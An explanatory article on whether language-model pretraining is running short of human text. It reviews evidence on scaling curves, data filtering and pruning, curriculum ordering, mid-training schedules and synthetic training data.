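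Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would understate the progress made at that point and exaggerate the later break. But that change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a drop in 2026.

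Techkoll reports, however, that METR looked for a matching break in two broad measures of ability, its own index and Epoch AI's, and found none. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning before an answer. OpenAI may have improved that skill while its pretraining loss was flat, and the indices would count the improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and its successor o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

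### Larger runs, better algorithms or better data

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's curve is that the company fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the curve bends at about the time of that model. According to gw, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in those two years, so it had a lot of unused compute once it solved its problems. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, which would leave time for further scale-ups between Spud and GPT-6.2.

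Anthropic's curve gives this account some support. If the whole industry had made a breakthrough in early 2026, both companies' curves should have turned sharply, but only OpenAI's did, and OpenAI had not been improving before then. Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen somewhat faster too, so a delay at OpenAI probably doesn't explain the whole change.

How much larger the runs would have had to be depends on the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss, which takes about 13 times the compute by the corrected Chinchilla formula. With a floor of 0.6 it takes about 40 times the compute, and with no floor at all it takes less than three times. The formula's exponents come from web text and may be different for code. So even if the algorithms never changed,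 the same drop could be the result of an ordinary increase in compute or an enormous one.

Better algorithms could also account for much of the improvement. In September, the AI company Magic reported that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the run used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost around $500,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough compute to train on only about 0.7 trillion tokens. Magic attributes the saving to its "pretraining recipe", which could include better data as well as better algorithms. But if a small company can save this much compute, OpenAI and Anthropic could plausibly have found large savings too.

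In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han found larger gains from better text than from better models. The mix of text also matters, and Raschka suggests that some future gains may come from working out how much code to include. Because OpenAI's test set is all code, a developer could probably lower the loss on it by training on a larger share of code, without using more text and perhaps without making the model better at anything else.

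These explanations don't exclude each other, and it may not be possible to say how much each contributed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% of the compute in a small run but make a very large run four times as efficient. If a company adopts this design and then builds a much larger model, part of the improvement comes from combining the two, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between the design and the increase in scale.

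We can't tell from this whether the companies are short of text, because neither has said how much unique data it used. Fresh text, more epochs over old text, model-written text and a larger network trained on the same text could all have produced the same points on the graph. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That would help to separate larger runs from the other explanations, but we would also need the number of unique tokens and the number of epochs to know whether text is short. The curves do show that any shortage had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026.

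The forecast has not failed either. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the shortage with model-written text, data from other fields and more efficient training, and they did not predict that progress would stop when the text ran out.

### Text as a brake on AI-driven progress

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Some researchers expect AI to find such advances itself in a "software intelligence explosion", with each generation of models improving the algorithms for the next so quickly that progress no longer has to wait for new chips. A lack of data might still slow progress, since faster AI research won't make people write faster. The web's stock of usable text grows by about 3% a year, which adds only about 3 trillion tokens annually.

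Whether that matters depends on what kind of advance the AI finds. Suppose it makes training 100 times more efficient on the same chips. If processing each token with each parameter takes a hundredth of the computing time, and model size and data should grow equally, the best use of the saving is a model ten times as large trained on ten times as many tokens. A developer now using 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, would want 360 trillion, more than three times the usable stock in the median estimate. If the model instead learns 100 times as much from each token, the best model is again ten times as large, but it needs only a tenth as much text as the developer uses now.

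It's unclear whether more advances have helped models learn more per token or reduced the computation per token. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If all of that came from learning more per token, it would offset the 2.4-fold yearly growth of training sets. But they don't know what share did, and some of the best-known advances, such as mixture-of-experts designs, mainly reduce the computation per token.

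Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often start from how fast training has become more efficient. Some of that progress probably came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and AI systems that take over the research won't have a second web to collect. Patel and Han write that if model-written text turns out to be of limited use, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much". They add that they have no particular reason to expect this.

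Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) reports Davidson's view that data bottlenecks would not stop an intelligence explosion. There are good arguments for this view. Once data became the scarce resource, AI researchers would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that need less of it, and people show that a learner can manage with far less text. Patel and Han also report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. And if the number of chips is fixed, a larger model has to process fewer tokens unless computation becomes more efficient, so the demand for text need not rise.

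A shortage of human text looks more likely to steer such an acceleration towards certain kinds of advance than to prevent it. But the size of the possible gains is also in doubt. In the same Forethought discussion, James Tillman questions an estimate of how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. The estimate rests on Chinchilla scaling, and its ideal learner is a brain the size of a honeybee's that studies for a million years. Such a learner would use computation very efficiently, but it would need a million years of experience to learn from.

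## Selecting and ordering data instead of adding more

A developer who can't get more text can still choose which of the available text to train on, and in what order. Developers already filter heavily. DCLM-Pool, a public archive of raw web pages, holds 240 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known training set filtered from it, holds about 3.8 trillion, less than 2% of the total.

### How a filter works

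Filtering starts with simple rules. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tried several of them separately on a random sample of DCLM-Pool. A test for English kept 28% of the text, a test for excessive repetition kept 45%, and a rule that a page must contain at least two common words such as "the" or "with" kept 50%. Applying these and similar rules together left 13%. Removing duplicates and filtering the remaining pages with a classifier reduced this to 2.1%.

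The classifier is a small, fast program that learns from examples which words are typical of good text. According to *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025), DCLM's good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers and from the top posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles these examples, so a clearly written page can score well even if it is wrong. The developer then discards every page that scores below a chosen threshold.

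The threshold also affects the size of model the text can support. By the 20-to-1 rule, 3.8 trillion tokens are enough for 190 billion parameters, or about 700 billion with four epochs. One epoch of the whole pool would be enough for 12 trillion parameters. Stricter filtering makes the average token more useful but leaves fewer of them, so it can raise or lower the useful size of a model.

### Pruning in theory

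Under a power law, cutting a model's error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can do much better than this if someone picks its training examples well.

"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" analyses a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts examples into two classes on either side of a flat boundary. The closer an example is to the boundary, the harder it is to classify. When the examples are random, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because fewer and fewer new ones land where the perceptron's classification is still uncertain. If it trains only on the hardest examples in a large pool, each one adds new information, and the error can fall exponentially with the number kept.

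Keeping the hard examples works only if the pool is large to begin with. With little data, the perceptron did better when trained on the easy examples, which show roughly where the boundary is. An image classifier also did better with easy examples when data was scarce and with hard ones when it was plentiful. The share kept also has to shrink as the pool grows, since with any fixed share the error eventually goes back to falling as a power law.

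The ranking also has to be accurate. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples using a second perceptron that had already learned roughly where the boundary was. When this perceptron's boundary was tilted 10 degrees from the true one, cutting a very large pool to less than 24% of its size brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, that threshold rose to 46%.

Pruning saves training compute, but someone still has to collect the large pool of data to prune. In the earlier active learning example of a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, only the nearest number on each side of the threshold matters in a pool of n random numbers. Someone who could pick out those two could train on them alone and locate the threshold as precisely as with the whole pool, but no more precisely. A precise answer therefore still requires a pool of millions of random numbers.

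In practice, selecting data has only modestly reduced the amount needed. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and most of the ranking methods they tried did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less.

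Web filters keep far less than 30% of the data and still help, probably because they mostly remove bad pages. Pruning ImageNet instead means choosing among good examples, since its makers had already removed most of the bad images. The success of web filters is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of web text. A strict filter keeps the best 10 billion, each as useful as three ordinary tokens, and a looser one keeps 30 billion, each as useful as two on average. These figures are invented, but the table uses Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for how repeated text loses value. The last three columns give the number of fresh, ordinary tokens that would be equally useful.

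| Tokens processed | Epochs over the strictly filtered text | Strict filter | Looser filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 30 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion |
| 100 billion | 10 | 230 billion | 190 billion | 100 billion |
| 500 billion | 50 | 460 billion | 640 billion | 450 billion |
| 1,000 billion | 100 | 480 billion | 860 billion | 780 billion |

The strict filter works best for short training runs. By 500 billion tokens, further training on its text brings almost no improvement, and the looser filter gives much better results. Unfiltered text overtakes the looser filter at about 1,250 billion tokens.

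Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best share of data to keep grows with the training budget for models that match images to captions. A popular filter kept about 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. After training on 128 million samples, or ten passes over the filtered pairs, the model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the unfiltered pool. Past 450 million samples, or about 35 passes, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. They estimated that the best share to keep was 10% for budgets up to 100 million samples, 20% up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

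The exact crossover may not apply to text. These models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons and may tolerate more repetition. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that strict filtering with repeated epochs was efficient for small German language models, but leaves open whether that holds at industrial scale.

### Large models and bad text

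Mohri and colleagues did the experiment with language models, on a pool of 670 million tokens. They trained each size of model for many epochs on the raw pool and on five filtered versions of it, tuning the weight decay. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did best on filtered text however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw pool than on any of the filtered versions.

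They then lowered the quality of the text by adding pages with the words in random order. This hurt the smallest model, but the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when scrambled pages outnumbered normal ones eight to one. (Mohri and colleagues expected even that model to catch up with more training.) A model still learns that "France" and "Paris" are related when both words appear on the same scrambled page.

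Their explanation is that a large network can handle bad text with parameters that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small network has to use the same parameters for both. If so, filtering partly substitutes for size. A developer who can afford a larger model can also use more of the web, and the extra parameters are then more useful than they would be on a small, clean dataset.

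But very few developers would have enough compute to benefit from dropping the filter. With a billion parameters, training on raw text overtook training on the output of one standard filter after about one epoch on the 670-million-token pool, three epochs on a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten on a pool of 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Using that much compute over four epochs would mean training a model of about 170 trillion parameters.

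The tests may also exaggerate how soon filters fail. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the 670-million-token pool, so models trained on its output had to repeat a tiny dataset. The filters also stayed fixed as compute grew, whereas a real developer would loosen them. Some text harms models of any size. A model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that claim. However, Mohri and colleagues found little such text when they searched the archive for a few school and university subjects.

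Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied how filtering changes the best model size. They trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and fitted a scaling law to each version. The version with the lowest loss at a small scale often didn't have the lowest loss at a larger one. At the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1, the best number of parameters differed between versions by a factor of up to 14, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of up to 182.

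I would not read much into the figure of 182.

This result comes from extending the fitted curves to thousands of times more compute than the largest of these models used. The fits imply that a perfect predictor would have a loss between 0.05 and 0.50, but real text is not that predictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69. The change in ranking with scale is easier to believe because it agrees with the other experiments.

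### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to separate progress in data from progress in models. Their training recipes range from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and include each year's changes to the network, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule. Their datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

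They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best model size in each case. They compared models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would have unfairly favoured models trained on text similar to the text used for evaluation. They measured each gain by how much less compute a newer dataset or recipe needed to match an older one's score.

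The earlier figures of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models are for the largest budget, and equal yearly gains of about 1.51 times and 1.24 times. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the period, well short of the 44-fold you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

If model size and data should grow equally with compute, a 12-fold saving means training a model about 3.5 times smaller on 3.5 times fewer tokens. The saving reduces the text a model has to process, but it doesn't show that a smaller collection can produce the same performance, since the newer datasets draw on far more of the web.

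Patel and Han warn that data may matter less for larger models because, as Mohri and colleagues also argue, a small model has little room for useless text. At 20 tokens per parameter, Patel and Han's largest runs would have processed only about 6 billion tokens, less than one epoch of even the smallest dataset, so they tested filtering under the conditions where it works best.

The experiment probably undervalues better models too. Many changes to network design mainly keep very large training runs from failing, so small runs don't show their benefit. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains it measured, when extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ operations, to two changes that matter more at larger scales: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute to Chinchilla's. Patel and Han's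 comparison includes neither change, because all their recipes use transformers and they chose the best size for each.

Another problem is that the tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English web prose. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and computer code, scored worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile's content didn't help on these tests, and they expect that tests of coding, for instance, would give very different results. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a classifier raised test scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from choosing text that resembles the tests.

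*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued a year earlier that data was behind much of the progress, though it also noted signs that better algorithms were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most software progress might come from better data, but cautions that changing some assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

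### The order of an infant's experience

A child's experience is unfiltered, but it comes in a particular order. A three-month-old can't sit up or crawl, so its view changes slowly. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes head-camera recordings in which infants see mostly faces at first and more hands later. Once infants start crawling and handling objects, their view changes faster and becomes more varied. Toddlers also hold objects close, which makes them look large and easy to separate from the background.

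Caregivers shape what a child hears. In *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), the speech recorded around three infants is mostly simple instructions and descriptions. Bazin and colleagues note that the sentences children hear grow more complex with age.

An infant's view can be better training data than an adult's view of the same scene. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained networks to connect objects with their names, using video from cameras worn by infants and their parents. With 200 naming events, networks trained on the infants' view got 16% right, while those trained on the parents' view got 8%.

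In 2023, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, tested whether the order matters as well. They had about 40 hours of video from head cameras worn by infants in each of three age groups, 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. One network learned to fill in hidden parts of the video, training on the youngest group first and the oldest last. Others trained on the groups in reverse order or on a random mixture. The researchers tested how well the networks' internal representations could be used to identify actions and the ways objects moved.

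The developmental order gave the best results with several kinds of network. Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to the youngest infants' views being simple and changing slowly. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby*, an account by the same group, suggests that slow, stable input may help a network learn what stays the same about an object before the scene gets complicated.

Order doesn't explain the whole effect. After the first stage, the network trained on the youngest infants' video already did better than those trained on the oldest infants' video, the mixture, or video from adults. The youngest infants' video may be better material for an untrained network. Each stage used only about 13 hours of video, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last over a childhood's worth of video.

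### Starting small

The idea that networks should learn language from simple to complex goes back to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. In 1993, he trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language if its memory was short at first and grew during training. Elman suggested that children might learn language well because their memories are limited.

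In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce Elman's result. Their networks learned the full language at least as well without starting on simple sentences, and starting that way hurt more when the sentences were more like English. They suspected that Elman's networks had begun with parameters too close to zero. Complex sentences often contain simple ones, so a network may not need separate training on the simple ones.

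Teams in the BabyLM challenge repeated the test many times with modern networks. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that 13 teams, or 42%, tried some form of curriculum in the first year. It was the most popular approach, but most of those teams saw no consistent improvement. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach the next year.

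Training orders based on a model's own learning have done better than orders designed by hand. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by how strongly each one affected a model's predictions. Across several settings, the best results were 12.4 percentage points above random order for one kind of network and 4.6 for another. The paper cautions that the gain may come from the mechanics of training rather than from any likeness to how children learn.

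Larger experiments on ordinary text have found moderate gains. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026), curricula reached the same performance as random order in 18 to 45% fewer steps, but most of the advantage came early in training. Used only as a warm-up before random order, they left a lasting improvement of up to 3.5%. Some curricula left out the hardest text, which could have helped regardless of order. Training on the same selected text in shuffled order beat ordinary random training but did worse than the ordered version, so selection and order both helped.

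Even a 45% cut in training steps is less than a twofold saving. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models went through the same phases of learning in every data order. Training was more stable in some orders than in others, but the differences narrowed as the models grew.

### Saving the best data for last

Developers of large models routinely use one kind of ordering, in which they train on ordinary web text first and switch near the end to a smaller, better collection, often rich in mathematics and code. This second stage is called mid-training. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the models trained this way. The reasoning is that a network partly forgets what it learned early, so it should be trained on the best text last.

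Saving the best text for last conflicts with another common practice. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, because smaller adjustments let the network settle. In one of Luo and colleagues' schedules, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so by the end, when the model saw the best text, the same error signal moved the parameters only about a three-hundredth as far.

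Luo and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, sorting the text from worst to best clearly beat random order. When they lowered the rate in the usual way, most of the advantage disappeared. They recovered it by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak and averaging the parameters from several late points in training, which smooths out noise without shrinking each update to the model. Together these changes raised the average test score by 1.64 percentage points over ordinary training on shuffled text. *Puro-2B* (2026) used a similar method, averaging six late versions of the model.

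*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found the same interaction in a simpler test, which increased the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then dropped, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually throughout.

The most thorough comparison is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), with over 250 runs. In its main experiments, a model trained first on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. If the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, the model learned more mathematics when the mathematical text was added earlier, mixed with web pages. If the rate stayed constant, saving that text for a separate final stage worked better. The best plan was to keep the rate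 high when the mathematical text was added and lower it only over the last 10 to 40% of the period that included it. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that put the same high-quality text into a different tenth of the training run each time. When the learning rate fell in steps, the best position for that text could be well before the end of the run.

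Another way to avoid the conflict is to change the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reason that good text gives a less noisy signal, so a model can make more frequent adjustments from smaller batches without becoming unstable. They cut the batch size when the good text is introduced, keep it low for most of the stage and raise it at the end. A mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained this way on 108 billion tokens of mid-training text, scored 1.7 percentage points higher on average than one trained on a standard schedule, and 4.2 points higher on a set of school mathematics problems.

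## Text written by models as training data

Developers who run short of human text can also train on text written by a language model, known as synthetic data. If that model learned everything it knows from a body of text, its output can't contain more information about the world than that text did, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. A new model with access to the original text would therefore seem to gain nothing from the first model's output.

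A network doesn't learn everything that its training text implies. Suppose a bridge's opening date, 1890, is on one page, and another page has only its engineer's age at the opening, 40. The engineer's birth year follows from the two pages, but a network trained on both may never infer it. If another model writes "the engineer was born in 1850", a network trained on that sentence can learn the date like any other stated fact.

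The model that writes the text may also have trained on far more text than the model that learns from it. Its writing then supplies information that was missing from the second model's own data. This helps a developer with a small collection of text, but not one whose best model has already trained on everything available.

Synthetic text can also gain information from an outside check. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and a set of tests passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 programs, 62 pass and 60 of those are correct, so keeping only the programs that pass raises the correct share from 60% to 97%. The tests add information about which programs work. An essay on medieval trade has no equivalent test, and Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, counts this kind of checking as a special advantage of code in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*.

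### Rephrasing web pages

The simplest method is to rewrite existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite pages from C4, a public web collection. They asked for four styles: prose simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They kept each passage under 300 tokens because the model often lost information from longer ones. They then trained networks of up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of original and rewritten text.

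Networks trained on original text plus rewrites by a model needed about a third of the compute or a fifth of the data to match networks trained only on original text. With 85 billion tokens of original text, adding rewrites raised the average score on eight tests of general understanding from 47.4% to 49.4%. Doubling the original text instead left the score at 47.3%. Cruder changes, such as swapping in synonyms or deleting random words, helped much less than rewriting.

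One result from Maini and colleagues suggests that rephrasing sometimes imparts new knowledge, although they conclude that it only speeds up learning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, training on rewritten text alone raised the score from 34% to 44%. They suspect that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rewrote the pages. If so, the model trained on its text learned something from Mistral that the original pages didn't contain.

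DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, developed the method further in *BeyondWeb* (2025), using a wider variety of formats and styles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% synthetic text needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text. Some of that 7.7-fold reduction comes from selection, because DatologyAI rewrote only high-quality pages. The reduction was 2.7-fold compared with Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic dataset from NVIDIA.

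A smaller experiment gives a better idea of what the rewriting contributes. DatologyAI trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 14 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, repeated twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion human tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
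| 10 billion human tokens plus summaries of them | 46.7% |
| 10 billion human tokens plus rewrites of them | 49.2% |
| 10 billion human tokens plus BeyondWeb text | 50.4% |

Rewrites of old text helped more than the same amount of fresh human text, which DatologyAI describes as breaking through the "data wall". But the models that produced the synthetic text had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges that the continuations may contain knowledge from outside the experiment, and the same could be true of the rewrites. The result therefore doesn't show that 10 billion human tokens contain enough to reach 50.4%.

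### Connecting the facts in a small library

Rewriting a page mostly keeps its facts in the same combinations. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to state facts that a text only implies. They took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 list the important people, places and concepts in each. GPT-4 then wrote about how pairs and triples of these were related, with the source text in its context. They trained Llama 3 8B further on the resulting 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the original texts.

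Training on the synthetic text raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books from 39% to 56%, without access to the books while answering. Guessing would score 25%. Training on the books themselves slightly lowered its accuracy. Letting the original model look up passages while answering raised its accuracy to 60%, so training on the synthetic text gave 80% of the improvement that looking up passages did.

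Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how much a text can imply. Suppose it mentions 1,000 things and links each one to λ others on average, at random. A learner that memorizes only stated links will know λ/1,000 of the possible pairs. If a writer follows the chains and spells out every indirect connection, the share of known pairs approaches about

(1 − ρ)², where ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

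Here ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that a chain of links ends soon. With two links each, the text states 0.2% of the pairs but implies about 63%. With 1.2 links each, it implies only about 10%. Further writing adds nothing once the writer has spelled out everything the text implies.

GPT-4 scored 51% on the questions without the books, so the smaller model can't have reached 56% just by learning what GPT-4 already remembered about them. But GPT-4 scored 86% when given the right text, and its reading skill may well have improved the text it wrote.

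*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kotha and others in which no stronger model supplied the training text. Llama 3.1 8B gained up to 3.5% in accuracy from repeated training on the same small library, and 16.6% from training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites. So a model can learn from text it wrote itself, but the text has to be competently written. Rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter model were of little use and sometimes did harm.

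Yang and colleagues had found that plain rephrasing soon stopped helping. But they abandoned it at 38 million tokens and left out the question-and-answer style, so the two results may be compatible.

### Learning to write related documents

Those experiments began with models that had already trained on trillions of tokens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, started from scratch and let no outside model write any of the text. Their method has four steps:

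1. Train a model on the available documents in the ordinary way.
2. Find pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it.
3. Train the model further to write one document of each pair when given the other.
4. Give it documents from the collection, have it write related ones, and train a new model on the originals and the new documents together.

For example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and coffee beans when given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it teaches a model little about what they have in common. To write one document from another, the model has to infer the subject they share.

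The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters, first with 10 billion unique tokens of human text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. Compared with repeating the human text for 20 epochs, including 75 billion synthetic tokens (37.5% of the budget) raised average accuracy on question-answering tests by 2.3 percentage points. Replacing the repeats with fresh human text raised it by 5.5 points, so synthetic text achieved 42% of the gain from fresh text. In a larger run, with 50 billion unique tokens and a budget of a trillion, synthetic text made up only 12.5% of the budget and achieved 48% of the gain.

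The larger run looks less successful on other measures. On held-out web text, synthetic data lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) by only 0.02, while more human text lowered it by 0.12. Synthetic data also raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 for more human text. All runs used the same training settings, so stronger regularization might have given the repeated text some of the same benefit.

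### Where the gains level off

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues tests synthetic text against a well-regularized baseline. The baseline, a 300-million-parameter network trained on 200 million tokens of web text with much the same setup as *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reached a loss of 3.55. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The loss fell with each increase in the number of rewrites but had almost levelled off by 32, at 3.41. The baseline would need 1.48 times as much human text to match that.

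The rewrites totaled about 3.7 billion tokens and had the same effect as about 96 million extra human-written tokens, so each human-written token had the effect of nearly 40 synthetic ones.

Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document, with the original at the end, increased the data saving to 1.64-fold. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting a model-written explanation of how each piece led to the next worked best, with a saving of 1.80-fold. These long documents allowed about five times as many training steps before overfitting, which seems to explain why their advantage over plain rephrasing grew with the amount of synthetic text.

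The gains also add to those from ensembles. With human text alone, the loss of an ensemble approached 3.31 as networks were added. Each kind of synthetic text lowered that limit by at least 0.12. Text that a network of the same kind generated without a source page didn't lower it. This suggests that the rewrites supply something that averaging networks cannot, although some of it may be Llama's own knowledge.

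If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a 1.8-fold saving would delay the shortage of human text by about eight months.

Other studies report larger savings under easier conditions. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Their web text was unfiltered, which left more room for improvement, and they measured loss mostly on text from other collections. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text.

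The best share of rephrased text in those experiments was about 30%, lower than the 50% that Maini and colleagues used. Textbook-style text, which a model writes from a topic instead of a source page, worked best at under 5% in small runs and at a somewhat higher share in larger ones. An 8-billion-parameter model produced more useful rewrites than a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

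*RePro* (2025) found that rewriting the pool of training text first gave better results in all five groups of tests than using the same total compute only for training. The models had about a billion parameters. The one trained without rewriting ran for four epochs over the best 29 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion.

One widely quoted estimate of where synthetic data stops helping is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on synthetic mathematics problems. They estimated that gains begin to fade at about 300 billion tokens, and that performance peaks at 1 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and at 4 trillion for a model with 3 billion. But they trained on at most 4.5 billion tokens. Their fitted curves also show the smaller model overtaking the larger one by the time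 each has trained on a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe.

### Whether larger models gain more

If larger models learn more from rewritten text, synthetic data raises the useful size of a network as well as its performance. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that larger models do learn more. When they increased the student model from 300 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the reduction in loss from each kind of synthetic text grew by at least 0.06. This also counts against the idea that rewrites help only because the student is much weaker than the model that wrote them.

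By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that as their models grew, a mixture with two thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind one with a third. Their fitted curves also suggest that large models would do worse on rephrased text alone than on web text. But they kept the total number of tokens fixed, so more synthetic text meant less fresh human text. In the megadocs experiments, no fresh human text was left, so synthetic text replaced further repetition. A large model may therefore gain more from synthetic text when fresh human text has run out.

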